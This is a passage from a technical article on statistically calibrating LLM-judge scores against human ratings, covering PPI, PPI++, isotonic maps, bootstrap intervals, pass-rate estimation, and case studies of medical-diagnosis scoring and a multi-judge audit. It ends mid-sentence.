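The method requires the rated outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the others, but it assumes nothing about how good the judge is. It works even with a poor calibration map. For example, the ordinary form of quantile matching, which raised the average of the 100 rated outputs to 4.10, gives the other 900 an average of 4.01. Subtracting its error on the rated outputs, 4.10 − 3.38 = 0.72, gives an estimate of 3.29. Survey statisticians used this formula, which they call the difference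 estimator, long before it was applied to machine learning.

However, bad predictions make the interval wide. The 100 human ratings alone give an average of 3.38, with an interval from 3.18 to 3.58, which is narrower than the PPI interval. Using the raw judge makes the estimate less precise because the differences between its scores and the human ratings vary more (1.09) than the ratings themselves do (1.02).

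*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by letting the data decide how much weight the judge gets:

average human rating + λ × (average judge score on unrated outputs − average judge score on rated outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the human ratings alone. The λ that minimizes the estimate's variance is the covariance of the judge's scores and the human ratings, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. In the example it is 0.42, so the estimate is 3.38 + 0.42 × (3.16 − 3.25) = 3.34. The judge scored the 900 unrated texts slightly lower than the 100 rated ones, which suggests that the rated sample was a little better than average, so the formula lowers the human average.

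| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores for the 900 | 3.16 | 3.09 to 3.23 | 0.14 |
| Human ratings of the 100 | 3.38 | 3.18 to 3.58 | 0.40 |
| PPI with raw scores | 3.29 | 3.07 to 3.51 | 0.43 |
| PPI++ | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.52 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic map, averaged over all 1,000 | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.51 | 0.34 |

In the Chatbot Arena data, PPI++ brought coverage close to 90%, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI. PPI++ clearly improves on the raw verdicts, but it may not improve on using the human votes alone. Chen and colleagues don't report intervals for that case. They used 10% of each dataset for calibration, or 41 to 49 votes, and the textbook formula for that many votes gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26.

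### Averaging isotonic scores

The last row of the table comes from the method that van der Laan and van der Laan call isotonic-calibrated PPI. The analyst fits an isotonic map to the rated outputs, applies it to every output, rated or not, and takes the plain average of the results.

With the map from the 100 outputs, the average for the other 900 is 0.06 × 2.40 + 0.53 × 2.98 + 0.32 × 3.80 + 0.09 × 4.40 = 3.34. The average for the rated 100 is 3.38, so the average for all 1,000 is (900 × 3.335 + 100 × 3.38)/1,000, which is also 3.34.

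The formula has no correction term because the correction would be zero. An isotonic map or a least-squares line gives the outputs it was fitted on the same average score as the human raters did. The averages no longer match if the analyst rounds the calibrated scores to whole numbers or fits the map on another dataset. In either case, the formula needs a correction term that subtracts the average error on the rated outputs.

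The estimate can be biased even when the map's average error on the calibration set is zero, because the same ratings are used to fit the map and to measure its errors. The map therefore partly fits the noise in that sample. This bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the number of ratings grows. Cross-fitting removes it by measuring the map's errors only on ratings left out of the fit, as in cross-validation. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) shows that this is consistently more powerful than permanently reserving some of the ratings for fitting.

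For the standard error, let ρ be the share of outputs with human ratings. Then

standard error = √( (ρ × V(human) + (1 − ρ) × V(human − calibrated))/n )

which is √((0.1 × 1.02 + 0.9 × 0.72)/100) = 0.087 in the example.

### Theory and experiments

In large samples, no other map that preserves the judge's order gives a smaller variance than the isotonic one, according to van der Laan and van der Laan. If the average human rating never falls as the judge's score rises, no map based on the score alone does better. The estimate is also at least as precise as the human average, since a flat line is one of the maps that isotonic regression can produce.

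PPI++ is nearly equivalent to calibrating with a straight line. A line is enough for yes/no verdicts because it can pass through any two points. With 1-to-5 scores, the steps in quality between scores may be uneven. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a judge that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3. They raised the average true quality of the outputs scored 3 from 3 up to 9, and left the others at 1 and 2. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage, but once the steps were uneven, methods that estimated a separate average for each score or fitted a smooth curve had narrower intervals than a line.

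The advantage of isotonic regression is much smaller in practice. In a simulation with 400 labels and a badly distorted score, the typical error was 0.0164 to 0.0166 for three calibration methods, including the line and the isotonic map, and 0.0172 for PPI. The three methods' nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 93% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. With only 20 labels, the isotonic map's coverage fell to 81–87%. Leaving each output out of the fit used to calibrate it raised coverage to 91–93%, but usually made the estimates a little worse. With so few labels, the ordinary average of the human ratings is probably safer.

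Van der Laan and van der Laan also tested the methods on public evaluation data, to estimate how often people preferred a model's answers. With 100 human labels, the typical error was 0.038 for the human average and 0.70 for PPI with raw scores, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. This is an extreme case, because some of the evaluators gave scores on a completely different scale. After linear calibration, the typical error was 0.037, an improvement over the human average equivalent to collecting about 3% more labels. On a second benchmark, about which of two answers was correct, the gain was equivalent to about 10% more labels. Lyu and Thompson also found small gains with workers' ratings.

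The standard PPI++ software keeps λ between 0 and 1. Removing that limit reduced the error in 29 of 30 tests on three scientific and census datasets. For judge scores, the limit matters mostly when the judge's scores vary less than human ratings, because the best λ can then be above 1.

### Two sources of error, and a bootstrap for both

The estimate of 3.34 could be wrong because the 1,000 outputs are only a sample of what the system might produce, and because the map from judge scores to human ratings comes from only 100 ratings. Treating the 1,000 calibrated scores as human ratings accounts for only the first source of error. Their standard deviation is 0.54, so the standard error would be 0.54/√1,000 = 0.017, and the interval would run from 3.31 to 3.37, which is a fifth as wide as the proper interval.

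Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the map. Landesberg and Narayan likewise attributed about 90% of the variance to the map when 5% of the outputs had labels. Having the judge score a million more outputs would therefore reduce the margin in the example only from 0.170 to 0.167. Having people rate another 100 of the same 1,000 outputs would reduce it to about 0.12.

A bootstrap includes both errors if it refits the map each time:

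1. Draw tasks with replacement from those with human ratings, and separately from those without, keeping the original number of each.
2. Fit a new isotonic map to the rated outputs in the draw.
3. Apply it to all the outputs in the draw and take the average.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of the 95% interval.

```
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
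from sklearn.isotonic import IsotonicRegression

# rated has columns task, judge and human
# unrated has columns task and judge

def average_rating(rated, unrated):
    g = IsotonicRegression(out_of_bounds="clip")
    g.fit(rated["judge"], rated["human"])
    scores = np.concatenate([rated["judge"], unrated["judge"]])
    return g.predict(scores).mean()

def draw(df, rng):
    tasks = [t for _, t in df.groupby("task")]
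    picks = rng.integers(len(tasks), size=len(tasks))
    return pd.concat([tasks[i] for i in picks])

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
runs = [average_rating(draw(rated, rng), draw(unrated, rng))
        for _ in range(2000)]
low, high = np.percentile(runs, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The code clips scores outside the fitted range because a bootstrap draw can miss every output with a judge score of 1, which leaves the map without a fitted value for that score. Only five of the 100 rated outputs have a judge score of 1, so about 12 of the 2,000 draws will contain none of them. Clipping is harmless when it happens that rarely. If it happens in a large share of the draws, people need to rate more low-scoring outputs.

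Drawing whole tasks matters when a task has several outputs, because the map's errors on those outputs may be correlated. The formula above ignores this correlation. If the 100 rated outputs came from 20 tasks with five outputs each, and the map's errors within a task correlated at 0.3, the margin would grow from 0.17 to about 0.25. If only some of a task's outputs have ratings, the code needs a small change so that it draws the whole task together.

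If the team deliberately rated more of the low-scoring outputs, it should weight the ratings when fitting the map, draw samples separately within each sampling group, and still count each of the system's outputs once in the final average.

### How much a judge can narrow the interval

Let R² be the share of the variance in human ratings that the calibrated scores explain. With a very large number of unrated outputs, the variance of the estimate is (1 − R²) times the variance of the plain human average, so the interval is narrower by

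1 − √(1 − R²)

In the example, R² is 0.29, so the judge's scores can narrow the confidence interval by at most 16%. With 900 unrated outputs, they narrow it by 14%.

| R² | Greatest possible narrowing | 100 human ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5% | 110 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 133 |
| 0.29 | 16% | 141 |
| 0.50 | 29% | 200 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 400 |

The R² of 0.29 is somewhat too high because it comes from the same ratings used for fitting. Leave-one-out errors give an R² of about 0.24, which means the interval can shrink by at most 13%. Noise in the human ratings also limits the R² that any judge can reach. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.6, R² can't be higher than 0.6, and the interval can't shrink by more than 37%.

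These gains are small but cheap. The 900 judge scores in the example are worth roughly 27 to 35 extra human ratings. They would cost less than $4, at Frohn's estimate of about $4 for 1,000 calls to GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, and that wouldn't buy many expert ratings.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a stricter limit for yes/no verdicts. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method can use the judge and n human labels to get a more precise estimate than n/(1 − r²) human labels would give alone. When the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, r² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of human labels.

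For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is wrong about 10 of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones. Then r² is 0.44, and the human labels give as much precision as 1.8 times as many labels would without the judge. If the judge instead misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones, r² is 0.20 and the factor falls to 1.25. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

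Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With yes/no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. Those judges are now old, but the proof applies to any models as long as judging is about as hard as the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four.

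A 1-to-5 rubric often meets the conditions under which the limit does not apply. For example, checking a summary against its source may be much easier than writing a good summary. The first result is more relevant to rubric scores because it corresponds to the R² ceiling above, which a team can estimate from its own ratings.

### Comparing two systems with one calibration

An analyst can compare two systems by estimating each one's average rating and subtracting. Collecting human ratings for only one system and using its calibration for both would halve the number of human ratings needed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

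The shared calibration used the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

corrected accuracy = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for wrong answers)/(pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

The table shows the results for biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
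| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | – |
| Raw judge | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

Gemma was the better model by almost five percentage points. Qwen's calibration made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a confidence interval far from zero. With the newer Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same method made Gemma look 22 points worse.

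The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and 60.5% of its wrong ones, but only 74.6% of Gemma's right answers. Using Qwen's figures, the formula turned Gemma's pass rate of 69.9% into (0.699 − 0.605)/(0.988 − 0.605) = 0.245, close to the 0.244 in the table. This calculation counted the judge's severity towards Gemma as wrong answers by Gemma, and dividing by the denominator, 0.383, made the error 2.6 times as large. A less accurate judge would make the error larger still, because the denominator would be smaller.

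Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before using one calibration for all of them, but that check alone isn't enough. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's accuracy differed so little between them that the difference could have been due to chance. The shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

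PPI++ used the same total number of human labels as the shared calibration, split between the two models. It got the direction right in biology, but its interval also missed the true difference. The estimate was nearly the same with the other judge (+0.137), which suggests that the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma. When a judge is this weak, the PPI++ estimate depends mostly on the human labels, so an unlucky sample of them can skew it.

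For 1-to-5 scores, the equivalent is a separate isotonic map for each system, fitted to ratings of that system's outputs. If both systems answered the same tasks, each bootstrap draw should use the same tasks for both, refit both maps and record the difference between the two averages. Variation in task difficulty that both systems share then cancels out of the difference.

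## What calibrated scores lose: spread, rare failures and pass rates

Each calibrated score estimates an average, so calibrated scores include fewer high and low values than human ratings do. In the 100-output example, the standard deviation is 1.01 for the human ratings, 1.04 for the judge's raw scores and 0.54 for the calibrated scores. People gave 50 outputs a 4 or 5, but only 10 calibrated scores reach 4. People gave 18 outputs a 1 or 2, but no calibrated score is below 2.40.

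Losing spread does not harm an estimate of a system's average rating, but it matters a lot to a team that counts how many outputs are good enough to use or how many are dangerous.

### Why the scores move together

The judge gave 35 of the 100 outputs a 4. People gave two of those outputs a 2, nine a 3, eighteen a 4 and six a 5. The calibration map gives all 35 a score of 3.80, because the judge's score contains no information about which of them people liked less. The differences within the group disappear from the calibrated scores and become prediction error:

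variance of human ratings = variance of calibrated scores + mean squared error

In the example, the variance of the human ratings (1.02) is the sum of the variance of the calibrated scores (0.29) and the variance they leave unexplained (0.72), apart from rounding. If R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the calibrated scores explain, the standard deviation of the calibrated scores is √R² times that of the human ratings. The calibrated scores are therefore half as spread out as the ratings when R² is 0.25, and less than a third as spread out when it is 0.09. A weak judge produces calibrated scores that are all close to the human average.

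Quantile matching keeps more of the spread, but at some cost in accuracy for individual outputs.

### When the gap between two systems shrinks

Calibration also tends to bring systems' average scores closer together. Whether that is a loss depends on why the judge's original scores were more spread out.

Suppose people give system A an average of 4 and system B an average of 3. A judge's scores equal the human ratings plus random errors, which cancel out over many outputs, so the judge's averages are also 4 and 3. If the errors vary as much as the ratings do, a line fitted to predict human ratings from judge scores, using equal numbers of outputs from both systems, has a slope of 0.5. The calibrated averages are then 3.75 and 3.25, so calibration has halved the correct gap of one point.

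If the judge exaggerates and people's averages are really 3.75 and 3.25, the same line gives the right answer. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* may be such a case, since its judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large as the human rater's. If the human rater was closer to the truth, comparisons with the untidied code have exaggerated how much the models improved it.

A team can't distinguish these two cases using only the raw and calibrated scores. It needs enough human ratings of both systems to fit a separate map for each, as in the previous section.

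### Fitting the map to the pass rate

Suppose a team wants to know what share of outputs people would rate 4 or higher. The true share is 50%, but only 10% of the calibrated scores reach 4. Most of the difference comes from the 35 outputs that the judge scored 4. People gave 24 of them a 4 or 5, but the average human rating across all 35 is 3.80, so calibration gives each one a 3.80 and none reaches 4.

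The remedy is to fit the isotonic map to the event itself. The analyst replaces each human rating with 1 if it is 4 or higher and 0 if it isn't, then runs the same algorithm. The shares of passing outputs for judge scores 1 to 5 are 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.69 and 0.90. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into 16/50 = 0.32. Each output's calibrated value is now the probability that a person would pass it, and the average of these probabilities is

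(5 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.32 + 35 × 0.69 + 10 × 0.90)/100 = 0.50

In scikit-learn, this takes one extra line:

```
passed = (human >= 4).astype(float)

p = IsotonicRegression(out_of_bounds="nan")
p.fit(judge, passed, sample_weight=weight)
pass_rate = p.predict(new_judge).mean()
```

The team can do the same for every level of the scale. The table shows the estimated probability of each event.

| Judge's score | Outputs | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 | Calibrated score |
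|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.40 |
| All | 100 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 3.38 |

The calibrated score in the last column is 1 plus the sum of the four probabilities in its row. The sum is exact here because the algorithm merged the same two scores each time. Otherwise it would be approximate. The bottom row gives the full distribution of human ratings. For example, 82% of the ratings were at least 3, so 18% were 1 or 2.

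| Method | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 50% | 18% |
| Raw judge scores | 45% | 25% |
| Calibrated scores | 10% | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, rounded | 45% | 5% |
| Average of event probabilities | 50% | 18% |

The last row has to match the first, because the fit used these same outputs. The method is useful for outputs that nobody has rated. For the 900 unrated outputs in the previous section, it gives a pass rate of 48% and a low-rating rate of 19%. Counting calibrated scores of 4 or more would have given a pass rate of 9%. The bootstrap from that section also works here if the analyst refits the event map in each draw.

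Averaging the probabilities estimates how many outputs pass, but not which ones. If the team has to label each output, the sensible rule is to pass those with a probability above 0.5, which are the ones the judge scored 4 or 5. This rule passes 45 outputs and disagrees with people on 29, the same as applying a cutoff of 4 to the raw scores, so calibration hasn't improved the individual verdicts. Applying that cutoff to the mean-calibrated scores would make them worse, with 42 disagreements.

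### Finding rare failures

Low ratings are harder to estimate than passes because there are fewer of them. People gave a 1 or 2 to three of the five outputs that the judge scored 1, so the map puts the probability of a low rating at 0.60. With only five outputs, the 95% interval is about 15% to 95%. None of the ten outputs that the judge scored 5 got a low rating, so the map puts the probability there at 0. But with only ten outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, so it would be wrong to report that outputs scored 5 carry no risk.

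The map also doesn't help much in finding the bad outputs. If reviewers read only the outputs more likely than not to get a low rating, they read five and find three of the 18 bad ones. To find 16 of them, they have to read all 55 outputs that the judge scored 3 or lower. Calibration can't shorten that list, though a better judge could.

### A hospital study before and after calibration

Bassett and colleagues ran into these problems in their April 2026 study of diagnoses at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of medical specialists reviewed 300 patients' records and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The researchers chose 139 of these cases roughly at random and the other 161 because the ward doctors' diagnoses disagreed most with those of AI models.

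Ten models then diagnosed the same patients from the notes, test results and scans. The three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared each diagnosis with the specialists'. The judges scored about one point lower than the specialists did. To correct this, the researchers had already fitted their 12 maps to the specialists' scores for 300 diagnoses from a wider set of 23 models and 30 diagnoses from the ward.

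The table shows a combined score, weighted 40% on the diagnosis, 40% on patient safety and 20% on the list of alternative diagnoses. It also shows how many cases had low scores, using a cutoff of 2 before calibration and 2.5 after.

| | Raw average | Calibrated average | Raw, below 2 | Calibrated, below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 29 of 288 | 1 of 288 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.19 | 3.95 | 28 of 287 | 0 of 287 |
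| o4-mini | 2.88 | 3.77 | 51 of 291 | 5 of 291 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 35 of 195 | 4 of 195 |
| Ward, random cases | 2.63 | 3.65 | 28 of 139 | 1 of 139 |
| Ward, disputed cases | 2.39 | 3.50 | 37 of 161 | 4 of 161 |

Bassett and colleagues report that calibration reduced the variation between best and worst from 29% to 13%. These percentages fit the gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward on the disputed cases. Among the ten models alone, the variation fell from 14% to 6%. Part of the reduction occurred because calibration raised the scores, which makes the same gap in points a smaller percentage. The gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward shrank from 0.96 to 0.51 points, but even if it had stayed at 0.96, it would have fallen from 29% to 24%.

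The researchers attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit, because the map raises all the scores but none can go above 5. That may explain part of the compression, but it can't be the main cause in general. In the 100-output example, the judge was hardly severe, and calibration still cut the spread by almost half.

The specialists' ratings could show whether the smaller gap is correct, but the specialists rated only 30 of the ward's diagnoses, so the average would be uncertain by about half a point either way.

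### What happened to the dangerous diagnoses

The low-score counts fell much further than the averages rose. Before calibration, 10% to 18% of each model's cases scored below the cutoff. Afterwards, the share was 2% or less for every model and for the ward.

The scores had risen by about a whole point, but the researchers raised the cutoff by only half a point, which they acknowledge made the test considerably stricter. A cutoff of about 3 would have matched the original test more closely. The calibrated scores had also moved closer together, which left fewer of them at the bottom. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

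It is also unclear which score they counted, because the text names the patient safety score and the table's caption names the combined score. The table counts scores below 2, but the discussion refers to scores of 2 or lower. A case where all three judges gave a 2, meaning major harm was probable, would count only under the discussion's definition.

A companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), reports error rates that can be used to estimate how often the specialists themselves gave low safety scores. Among diagnoses that the specialists had scored 1 or 2 for safety, it counted a severe error when a judge's score was at least three points higher. The error rates were 5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2% for the three judges and 4.2% for their average. Those percentages fit 5, 7, 3 and 4 errors out of 95 diagnoses, so the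 specialists must have given a 1 or 2 to about 95 of the 330 diagnoses, or 29%.

The 330 diagnoses included some from older and weaker models, so the rate for the ten newer models may well be lower than 29%, but it is very unlikely to be 2%. The calibrated counts are not estimates of how often specialists would consider a diagnosis dangerous. Fitting a map from the judge's score to the probability that the specialists gave a 1 or 2 would have provided such an estimate from the same data.

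The severe-error rates come from raw scores, and the judges' severity probably helped keep them low. If the specialists gave a diagnosis a 1 and a judge gave it a 3, the scores differ by two points. Calibration might raise the 3 to a 4, and the three-point difference would then count as a severe error. A team that uses a judge to screen for dangerous output may prefer to keep some of the judge's severity.

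Averaging the three judges didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In eight cases, at least one judge made a severe error, and in five of those a majority did. Some of these errors weren't clearly the judges' fault. In one case, the specialists marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis, although it was on the list. In another, they were worried about a stroke in a young patient, but the judges hadn't been told the patient's age.

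### Comparing the judges with other specialists

A second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses with roughly the same information as the judges. Rouillard and colleagues compared both the judges and this second panel with the first panel.

| | Diagnosis | Alternatives | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, judges' average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, second panel | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
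| Weighted kappa, judges' average, raw | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, judges' average, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, second panel | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The judges agreed with the first panel more closely than the second panel did on every criterion. The second panel's figures are rough because they come from 30 diagnoses. On those 30 alone, the judges still had the higher rank correlation in at least 76% of bootstrap samples for each criterion. Calibration barely changed this advantage.

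The calibrated judges also had smaller squared errors than the second panel on all four criteria, but this is weaker evidence because calibrated scores stay near the average, which gives them an advantage in squared error. The second panel's correlations were all below 0.5, so a program that always gave the average score would probably have had smaller squared errors than the panel too, as with the raw judge in the 100-output example.

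Calibration didn't improve agreement for every judge. For o3, weighted kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.46 for the diagnosis, and slightly for reasoning and safety, although none of these changes was statistically significant. The narrower spread of calibrated scores can lower kappa, and o3, as the least severe of the three judges, had the least to gain from correcting the overall level of its scores.

The specialists' ratings weren't always a good standard. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to reconsider the 20 cases where the models disagreed most with the first panel. When the judges used the senior specialists' diagnoses as the reference, the models' raw scores averaged 2.93 and the first panel's 2.57. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the panel according to the text and the table's figures (the caption says seven), but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so with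 more than 95% confidence.

These 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 280, because the researchers chose them for the size of the disagreement. The senior specialists could also see both sets of diagnoses, so the models' answers may have influenced them. But very low scores are the ones most likely to be caused by an error in the reference. A calibration map fitted to the first panel's ratings reproduces the panel's mistakes too, so someone should read the lowest-scoring outputs before calling them failures.

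### Thirty-three judge configurations and one pass rate

Lyu and Thompson directly measured the error in pass rates in their October 2026 audit of 33 judge configurations from six model families. Workers gave 61.1% of the 4,501 test responses at least a 7 out of 9, the threshold for being usable without edits.

| Judge | Mean bias | Share scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
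| Qwen3.5 9B | −1.09 | 47.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned on workers' ratings | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |

All 33 configurations had a mean bias statistically different from zero, and 29 scored lower than the workers on average. The median bias was −1.18 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a lower score than the worker for 86% of responses. Anyone using it to measure how much office work AI can do would have concluded that almost none of the output was usable, while anyone using Llama 3.3 would have concluded that nearly all of it was.

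GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest bias, but its scores bunched together near the pass mark, and the pass rate based on them was 17 percentage points too high.

The errors carried over to conclusions about occupations. Workers found most responses acceptable in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, almost the same as the 31.3% for a rule that calls every occupation acceptable.

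Lyu and Thompson then fitted isotonic maps with five-fold cross-validation. This left a mean bias of at most 0.003 points for the 32 configurations that had scored nearly all the responses. But even the best calibrated scores explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. By the formula above, those scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, which is 0.29 times the workers' ratings' 1.94. An unknown part of the unexplained variance is noise in the workers' single ratings.

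The next table shows how far each method's pass rate was from the workers', in percentage points.

| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, cutoff at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Constant added, cutoff at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Straight line, cutoff at 7 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic map, cutoff at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic map fitted to passes, averaged | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Workers' pass rate in the other folds, no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

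Calibrating to the average rating more than halved the typical error in the pass rate, but the error was still 10.7 points. The workers' average was 6.97, just below the pass mark of 7, so the calibrated scores were clustered around it. If about half of them were above the pass mark, the pass rate would be about 50% and the error about 11 points, close to what the audit found. The workers gave many 8s and 9s, but a long tail of low ratings pulled the average down, which is how 61.1% could pass when the average was below 7.

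Fitting the map to passes and failures removed almost all of the error. The method in the last row does just as well, even though it ignores the judge and predicts the same probability for every response, which is the workers' pass rate in the rest of the data. A correct overall pass rate after calibration therefore shows only that the human ratings were averaged properly.

### Checking that the judge adds something

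The Brier score can separate a useful judge from a constant prediction. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the 100-output example, always predicting 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the event map gives 0.20. The skill score is the relative improvement over the constant, 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The analyst should calculate the skill score on held-out outputs, since the value here is slightly too high.

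*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applied the same test to predicted probabilities that documents would pass a rubric's criteria. The skill score was 0.814, but the outcomes were the judge's own yes/no answers, so the score shows how well the method predicted the judge. A team that wants to predict human verdicts needs to use them as the outcomes in the test.

Lyu and Thompson suggest another useful control, a simple program that predicts ratings from the words in a response. In 64.3% of pairs, their program picked the response that workers preferred, compared with 65.8% for the best judge. Its mean bias was only −0.05, but it estimated the pass rate at 43.5% because its predictions were also close to the average.

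The audit also found that changing the prompt can remove differences between tasks that calibration can't restore. Lyu and Thompson had one fine-tuned judge score about five responses to a task together, with examples, instead of scoring each one separately. Its rank correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with the workers' average for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The judge seems to have ranked the responses within each task, so a task with five good responses got scores similar to one with five poor ones. They set criteria for this result in advance, and it held up on separate data. But the result was clear only for this fine-tuned model, and the workers' averages were themselves unreliable, so it may not be a general problem with scoring responses together.

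### When to show the raw scores too

Rouillard and colleagues defend isotonic calibration because it assumes little about the shape of the relationship, keeps the order of the scores and works with a few hundred ratings. Their maps hardly changed from one fold to another. Calibration removed an average error of about one point and cut the typical error in individual scores (the root mean squared error) from 1.4–1.7 points to 1.00–1.33. The ranking of eight systems also stayed close to the specialists', with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after.

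This is a good case for using calibrated scores to estimate averages, since a raw average of 2.5 for the ward would have misrepresented what specialists thought of their colleagues' work. But a typical error of 1.33 points in the safety score is still large. Specialists could easily have given a 2 to a diagnosis with a calibrated score of 3.5, and none of the arguments for calibration covers such errors in individual scores.

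| What the team reports | Calibrated figure | Raw scores to show with it |
|---|---|---|
| One system's average rating | Average of the calibrated scores | The raw average, so that readers can see the size of the correction |
| The gap between two systems | Difference between the calibrated averages | Both raw averages, and the human averages if people rated both systems |
| A pass rate | Average probability from a map fitted to passes | The raw pass rate at the same cutoff |
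| A rate of serious failures | Average probability from a map fitted to failures | The number of raw scores at each low level |
| Outputs for people to review | None needed | The raw score for each output and criterion |
| A chart of how scores are distributed | Estimated share at each level, from the event maps | The raw distribution |

Raw scores matter most in the rows about failures and reviews. Bassett and colleagues published both raw and calibrated results. From the calibrated results alone, a reader would have seen low scores for at most 2% of any model's diagnoses, compared with 10% to 18% in the raw results. The raw percentages aren't reliable estimates of danger either, because the judges were too severe, but the raw scores do show which cases need a doctor's attention.

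For pass rates, Lyu and Thompson recommend reporting results at several cutoffs, along with the ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the human raters'. A single cutoff can be unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the workers' majority in 88% of occupations when the cutoff was 6, and in 48% when it was 8. An event map is valid only for the cutoff it was fitted to, so a team that may change the cutoff later should keep the individual human ratings and fit a new map for each new cutoff.

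## Reusing a calibration on a new system, judge or task

Human ratings are the expensive part of calibration, so a team that has fitted a map for one system will want to use it for the next one too. Whether it can depends on the residuals, which are the human ratings minus the calibrated scores. For any set of outputs,

average human rating = average calibrated score + average residual

The map therefore gives the right average for a new system only if the residuals on that system's outputs average zero. Landesberg and Narayan make this their condition for reuse. Isotonic regression guarantees a zero average on the calibration set but not on other outputs.

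The condition covers only the average, so a map could be half a point too low for the judge's 2s and half a point too high for its 4s, and the errors could cancel out. A team that needs accurate individual scores should also check the average residual within each band of judge scores. For a pass rate, the residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability.

### Checking a map with 50 new ratings

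Suppose a team applies the map from the 100-output example to a new version of its chatbot. People rate 50 randomly chosen outputs from the new version, and the residuals average −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.85. The standard error is 0.85/√50 = 0.12, so the 95% interval is about −0.64 to −0.16. The interval excludes zero, so the map fails on the new version, where its scores are too high on average.

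Smaller shifts take more ratings to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2, the team needs about

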